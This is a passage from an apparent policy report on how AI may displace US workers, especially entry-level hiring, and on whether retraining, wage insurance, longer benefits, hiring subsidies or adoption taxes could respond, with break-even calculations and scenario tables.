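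The shortfall among young workers was still growing in July 2025, when it reached 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

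A 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a claims clerk doesn't count as a displaced worker, because she was never laid off. She usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so she isn't notified to attend a job search meeting, and there is no layoff for an investigator to certify. Programs that begin with a layoff would miss most of the harm in these figures.

AI may not be the main cause of that harm. The gap shrinks when the economists account for the education that occupations require. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive borrowing a less likely explanation. Other researchers have found similar drops in hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and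 Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The institute dates those drops from 2022, but few firms had used AI by the end of that year.

The best evidence against an effect of chatbots on pay and employment comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had changed the average user's earnings and hours by no more than 2%. Young Danes' employment in exposed occupations had fallen, as in the United States, but it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces.

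This seriously weakens the case that AI caused the decline, but doesn't rule it out. A firm might hire fewer juniors because it expects to need fewer soon, or because a rival that uses AI has taken its customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would miss these effects. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since. AI probably explains part of the fall in entry-level hiring, though nobody has shown how much, and there is little sign that it has displaced many experienced workers.

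### How the China shock compares

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) reports that workers in the industries disrupted by Chinese imports made up only 1.6% of the American workforce. It cites an estimate that the average worker in an exposed industry lost half a year's pay in total between 1992 and 2007. AI could affect many more people. The ten occupations that Manning and colleagues consider both highly exposed and least able to cope employ 4.2% of the workforce. If AI eliminated a tenth of the jobs in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, the loss would be 3.7 million jobs, nearly twice the 2 million that Chinese imports may have eliminated.

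Those workers also moved slowly. Lehr and Restrepo's model matches the evidence on lost income only if people leave the disrupted industries at a rate of 1.8% a year and routine jobs that machines or software could do at 2.7% a year. At those rates, 16% of the first group and 24% of the second would have left after ten years. People would move faster after a sudden layoff, because they would have more reason to move than people who could keep their old jobs at lower pay. But if AI emptied an occupation in two years, people would have to move many times faster than they did in either episode.

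### How long the new occupation has to last

Retraining is a bet that the new job will outlast the cost of preparing for it. Suppose a course raises a worker's pay by *g* a year, the interest rate is *r*, and there is a probability *d* each year that the new occupation disappears and takes the gain with it. The gain is then worth:

value today = *g* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

The risk reduces the value of later years as interest does. At 3% interest, a gain of $1,000 a year is worth about $33,300 if the occupation is certain to last, but only $12,500 if *d* is 5%. That is less than the $13,000 an average course costs. The course breaks even when *d* is about 4.7%, which means the occupation lasts 21 years on average. If a course costs the same but raises pay by $5,000, as a few sector programs have done, it breaks even when *d* is about 35%, which means the occupation lasts less than three years on average.

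The formula leaves out the pay a trainee gives up and the date she retires. The table adds the $14,900 in pay that Carol, the claims clerk, would lose during her course, and then assumes that she is 52 and will work for another 13 years.

| Highest yearly risk at which the course breaks even | Gain of $1,000 a year | Gain of $5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Course cost only | 4.7% | 35% |
| With $14,900 in lost pay | 0.6% | 15% |
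| With lost pay and 13 working years left | Never breaks even | 13% |

Building a course also takes time, because a college has to choose an occupation, find teachers and get approval, and then the first students have to finish. If graduates start work two years after the college commits the money, the break-even risk in the first row falls from 4.7% to 3.7% for the smaller gain, and from 35% to 20% for the larger one. A provider that already has relationships with teachers and employers can avoid much of that delay, but the best sector programs took years to build them.

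Two figures give a rough idea of how large *d* is in practice. The official projection of a 17% fall in payroll clerks over ten years works out at 1.8% a year, and the 11% fall among young workers in exposed occupations is about 3.2% a year. Neither figure is a person's risk of losing her job, since occupations also shrink when employers don't replace people who retire. But a newly retrained worker is a beginner, and hiring of beginners seems to have slowed. The Stanford data measure age, not experience, so it is unclear whether a 45-year-old beginner faces the same problem.

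The formula also omits two things that have opposite effects on the value of training. A second layoff could cost Carol more than the gain from the course. But the formula treats *g* as fixed, when it depends on what she would have earned without training. If the other clerical jobs she could get are also disappearing, a nursing job is worth more to her by comparison.

On these figures, a very good course can still be worth its cost when occupations change rapidly, but an average one is a poor investment for someone like Carol even if the new occupation is nearly safe from AI. Improving the quality of training therefore matters more than predicting exactly how long each occupation will last.

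### Places for one in six

WIOA pays for little training compared with what a large shock would require. In the year to June 2024, 119,596 people were in training under its program for adults and 38,590 under its program for displaced workers, according to the Department of Labor. That is about 158,000 people, or slightly fewer if some enrolled in both. The table compares this with one million and five million extra layoffs in a year. It assumes that 40% of the people laid off want a course, close to the share that trained in the WIA trial without the program's money.

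| | One million layoffs | Five million layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those laid off who could train if they got every existing place | 16% | 3% |
| Applicants per existing place | 2.5 | 13 |
| Cost of average courses for the 40% | $5.2 billion | $26 billion |
| Cost of a Nevada-style meeting for everyone | $0.2 billion | $1 billion |
| Advisers needed for those meetings | 1,100 | 5,400 |

The first row overstates how many places are available, because other people are already using them. The federal grant for WIOA's adult program was about $881 million in the same year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Service Data for the Adult Activities Program*, so the lower of the two training costs is about six times as large. The last row assumes that each adviser holds 20 one-hour meetings a week for 46 weeks. Even after five million layoffs, each of the country's job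 centers would need about two extra advisers, whom a government could plausibly hire within months.

Community colleges and employers would absorb some of the demand for training. France more than doubled its number of apprentices to 1 million in five years, according to Work Shift's account of a paper by Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser. The government paid a large subsidy for each apprentice, and most of the growth was in higher education. Governments can therefore create hundreds of thousands of places, but many displaced workers could not wait five years.

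Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models what happens when workers reach a retraining system with limited capacity too quickly. AI adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The largest yearly number of newly displaced workers is:

peak per year = total displaced × *κ* ÷ 4

Here *κ* is the speed of adoption, and adoption takes about 4.4 ÷ *κ* years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. If AI displaces five million people in total, displacement peaks at 500,000 people a year when that rise takes 11 years, and at 2.5 million a year when it takes a little over two years. With faster adoption, the queue for training is much longer and more people permanently stop looking for work.

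In the model, faster adoption permanently shrinks the workforce, and a country with more training capacity can safely adopt AI faster. Both results follow from the assumptions that retraining is the only way back into work and that discouraged people never return. Real workers often find jobs without training, so the model is useful for seeing why speed matters but probably overstates what more training places would achieve.

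### When the neighboring jobs go too

If AI affects only a few occupations, Carol can move to a similar occupation. But if a million office workers lost their jobs and one in ten applied for the 102,200 yearly openings for financial clerks, each opening would have roughly one more applicant than usual. Employers adopting AI might also not replace people who leave, so the openings would disappear before any layoffs appeared in the statistics.

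People find it much harder to move into work unlike their own than into similar work. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men responded to two waves of technology. After 1900, electricity and the assembly line raised demand for manufacturing work, and older and younger men moved into it to a similar extent. After 1980, computers raised pay in the occupations that benefited most from them, but employment there hardly grew faster than elsewhere until after 2000. All of the extra growth came from younger workers.

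The economists' explanation is that factory work in 1900 resembled what men were already doing, while computer-intensive work in 1980 did not. Two episodes can't prove this, since much else about the economy had changed between them, but the explanation fits the finding that few older Danes enrolled in degrees after an injury. It suggests that if AI leaves only jobs very different from office work, mostly young people will fill them.

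Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar are unsure which pattern AI will follow. In *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (2025), they suggest that language models may be easy to use with existing skills, which would speed up adjustment, while more advanced AI may need skills that few people have. Early Danish data slightly support the hopeful view. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and that earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who changed than for other employed workers. But few people made these moves, they did so by choice, and many went into office support and IT support, which are also exposed to AI.

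### Whether to slow adoption

If workers can't move quickly, a government could try to slow the change. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on automating routine jobs would have been 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, falling gradually after that. In their model, the tax would have eliminated the overall loss to workers in those jobs, equal to 1% to 3% of their lifetime welfare. A tax of 5% to 10% on Chinese imports would have helped less, reducing a loss of between 9.5% and 12% to just under 9%.

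Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slower invention. A small tax delays the use of machines that were barely cheaper than workers, so the economy loses little output, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower invention makes every machine worse and raises no revenue. Their result therefore supports a temporary tax on the use of AI, but not slower research.

The economists also say that direct help for disrupted workers would be better than a tax if the government could identify those workers cheaply. Trade Adjustment Assistance shows how hard that is. A tax on AI would pose a similar problem, since tax officials would have to distinguish software that replaces clerks from software that helps them. Officials would also have to set the rate while the change was happening, whereas the economists had decades of data.

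### Eight responses in three scenarios

The table judges each response in three invented cases:

- **Slow and narrow:** AI removes 100,000 jobs a year for ten years in a few clerical occupations.
- **Fast and narrow:** AI removes the same million jobs in two years, while other employers keep hiring.
- **Fast and broad:** AI removes five million jobs in two years across most office occupations, and hiring falls elsewhere.

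"Evidence" means a study tested a similar case, though never one where AI caused the displacement. "Inference" means the judgment comes from reasoning about how the response works.

| Response | Slow and narrow | Fast and narrow | Fast and broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search help | Modest gain at low cost (evidence) | Useful if it leads to other occupations (inference) | Mostly changes who gets the jobs (evidence from slack markets) |
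| Occupational advice | Works while few people get it (evidence) | Weaker as more people get the same list (evidence) | Little use (inference) |
| Sector training | Large gains at the best programs (evidence, low earners only) | Still worthwhile, but too few places (inference) | Helps a small minority (inference) |
| Long retraining | Can pay for younger workers (evidence) | At its most useful (inference) | A gamble on which jobs survive (inference) |
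| Wage insurance | Speeds return to work for over-50s (evidence) | Probably useful at other ages too (inference) | Weak without vacancies (inference) |
| Longer benefits | Seldom needed (inference) | Give people time to train (inference) | Most dependable support (inference) |
| Hiring subsidies | Can raise employment (evidence) | May help career changers get a start (inference) | Weak if firms don't need staff (inference) |
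| Short-time work | Delays moves that people need to make (inference) | Gives people time to train before a layoff (inference) | Slows layoffs at high cost (inference) |

Job search assistance is the easiest response to expand, but its value depends on vacancies, as the Swedish trial showed. If AI displaces workers quickly and in many occupations, meetings with an adviser would not put many more people in work, but they might still be worth their cost because the adviser can explain benefits and identify the people who most need training.

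Long retraining costs workers less when jobs are scarce, because they give up less pay to study. The woman in the earlier example could earn $40,000 now or $50,000 after two years of college. If she gives up two years' pay, her course breaks even at a yearly risk of 9.5%, before tuition. If she would have been unemployed for one of those years anyway, it breaks even at 22%. In the fast and narrow case, she gives up less pay and employers in other fields are still hiring. In the fast and broad case, she also gives up less pay, but many more graduates may be competing for the safe jobs, which could reduce the extra $10,000.

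Wage insurance worked while unemployment was high after 2009, but few people were eligible. If five million were eligible, many would find no job and so have no wages for the insurance to top up. Those who did find work might face larger pay cuts than the insurance's $10,000 limit was meant to cover.

Longer benefits protect income whether or not anyone is hiring. Trade Adjustment Assistance typically paid $15,000 a year in extended benefits. At that rate, another six months would cost $7,500 a person, or $37.5 billion for five million people. Longer benefits would also let more people take longer courses. But some people would search less hard, which does more harm when displacement is slow and limited to a few occupations, because they could have found work. A rule that lengthened benefits only when unemployment rose would avoid much of that harm.

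A hiring subsidy pays an employer part of a new worker's wages. In the studies that Card and colleagues pooled, subsidized private jobs raised participants' later employment, but most of those studies left out the people employers passed over. Subsidies also go to hires that would have happened anyway. If a firm gets $5,000 each for 100 hires and would have made 80 of them without the subsidy, each of the 20 extra jobs costs $25,000. A subsidy makes the most sense for career changers, whom an employer may see as a risk until they have worked for a few months.

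Under short-time work, a firm cuts hours instead of laying off some of its staff, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. This keeps workers in jobs that suit them unusually well, and the loss of such good matches explained more than half of the fall in hourly pay after layoffs in Washington State. Short-time work is therefore valuable in a temporary slump, but if software has permanently replaced the work, the match is already worth less and the scheme only postpones the layoff. It could still be useful if workers spent the free hours in class, since Jacobson and colleagues recommended that long-tenured workers train while still employed.

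### The case for and against relying on retraining

Retraining is among the most popular policies for AI job losses, but Jacobs gives three reasons besides its weak record to doubt it. There may be too few good jobs to retrain for, so even the best sector programs might only change who gets those jobs. Many people can't or won't retrain, particularly those with no savings or only a few years left before retirement. And course planners have often sent people from one occupation at risk of automation into another.

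The capacity figures strengthen the first objection. If five million people were offered typical courses and employment rose by 2.5 percentage points, as it did on average in the American trials, 125,000 more people would have jobs. Work Shift quotes the review that Anthropic published as saying that effects this small "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets*, by Will Raderman, answers the third objection. Raderman argues that if nobody knows which occupations will grow, Congress should fund many kinds of training, let workers choose, and make it easy to move money when demand changes. He worries that money for health care courses, for example, could stay reserved for them after other fields start growing faster. The essay also calls for states to add job titles, locations and hours to their wage records,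 so that analysts can see which courses work. These changes would make training less risky if AI displaces workers in a few occupations, but they would help less if it displaces workers in many, because there would be fewer growing fields to move the money to.

Even the sceptical review favors spending more on the best programs now. It recommends quickly expanding one leading program for a specific group of workers and measuring the results, according to Anthropic. This makes sense because programs take years to grow, and a government that waits for mass layoffs will have only ordinary courses to offer. But the case for expansion rests on a few programs that others have struggled to copy, so it doesn't support a large increase in ordinary vouchers.

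RAISE US, a nonpartisan organization that works on the transition to AI, has raised more than $500 million. Its co-chair Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, says the country should prepare for an AI jobs shock as it would for a natural disaster. At the average price of a course, $500 million would pay for about 38,000 places, just under a tenth of the 400,000 needed if 40% of a million displaced workers wanted one. The money could do more good if it paid for trials that showed governments which programs to expand.

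Lipson, who advises RAISE US, proposes a separate strategy for people starting their careers, which begins with finding out why employers aren't hiring them. They may lack skills, they may not be finding the right employers, they may cost more than they produce at first, or there may be too few jobs. Training addresses the first problem, search help the second and subsidies the third, but none of them does much about a shortage of jobs. Lipson acknowledges that training alone can't make up for a fall in entry-level hiring.

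Other proposals focus on income. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for anyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, so no one would have to prove that AI caused a layoff. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes having unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Union membership in the United States, unlike in Denmark, is at a historic low, so this would take longer to set up than raising existing benefits.

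The proposals also differ over how much to do before the damage is clear. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts uneven effects and favors targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping intervention. That approach suits both narrow scenarios. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job losses would need other policies as well as unemployment benefits. This is true in the fast and broad scenario, because benefits keep people out of poverty but don't create jobs.

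Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of AI job losses does not justify failing to help workers now. The argument is strongest for measures that help in every scenario, such as better benefits and advisers with time for each person. It is weaker for a large training program aimed at particular occupations, because the program could be out of date before its first students graduate.
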